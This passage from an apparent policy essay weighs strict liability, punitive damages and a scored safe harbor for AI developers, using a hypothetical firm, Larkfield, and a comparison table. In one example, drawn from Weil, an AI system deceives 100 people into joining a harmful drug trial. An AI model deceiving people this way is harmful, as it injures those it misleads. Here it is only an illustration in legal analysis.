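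Some legislators have moved in this direction. AI Frontiers describes a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer liable to injured non-users if the model's actions would have been negligent or intentional had a person taken them. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that U.S. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

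Forecasts matter again in Weil's plan for punitive damages after smaller accidents, because a jury has to estimate the chance of an uninsurable catastrophe. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a harmful drug trial, and the jury finds that deploying it also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Weil accepts that such estimates are very hard to make, but argues that regulators have to make them too, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed.

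In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls the threat to innovation the strongest argument against strict liability. Ramakrishnan also worries about this threat. Weil answers that the government can directly subsidize AI development that benefits the public. Another difficulty is that developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this and suggests basing those damages on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

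Strict liability makes an accurate private forecast valuable to Larkfield. If the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss is really 5%, the company's expected liability is $50 million a year, even if no victim could prove that its testers had skipped an attack. If it knew this, it would gladly spend $10 million on the monitoring system. But it would owe the same damages after an accident whether it had published 0.1%, 5% or nothing, so it has little reason to share what it learns.

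| | Under the scored safe harbor | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next model crosses the threshold within 12 months | Publishes 40%, with a method and a date | Publishes nothing, or a figure that helps sales |
| Yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss | Publishes whatever ordinary law makes cheapest | Publishes nothing, unless another law requires it |
| Better forecasting | Pays for it to reduce the fee | Pays for it to avoid costly accidents |

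Under strict liability, SB 53 and consumer-protection law would still restrain Larkfield from publishing a misleading figure. If insurance were compulsory, at least the insurer would see Larkfield's private estimate, but might keep it confidential. A legislature could also combine the two designs by keeping the scoring fee and dropping the immunity, since the fee rewards reporting an honest probability whether or not anyone can sue.
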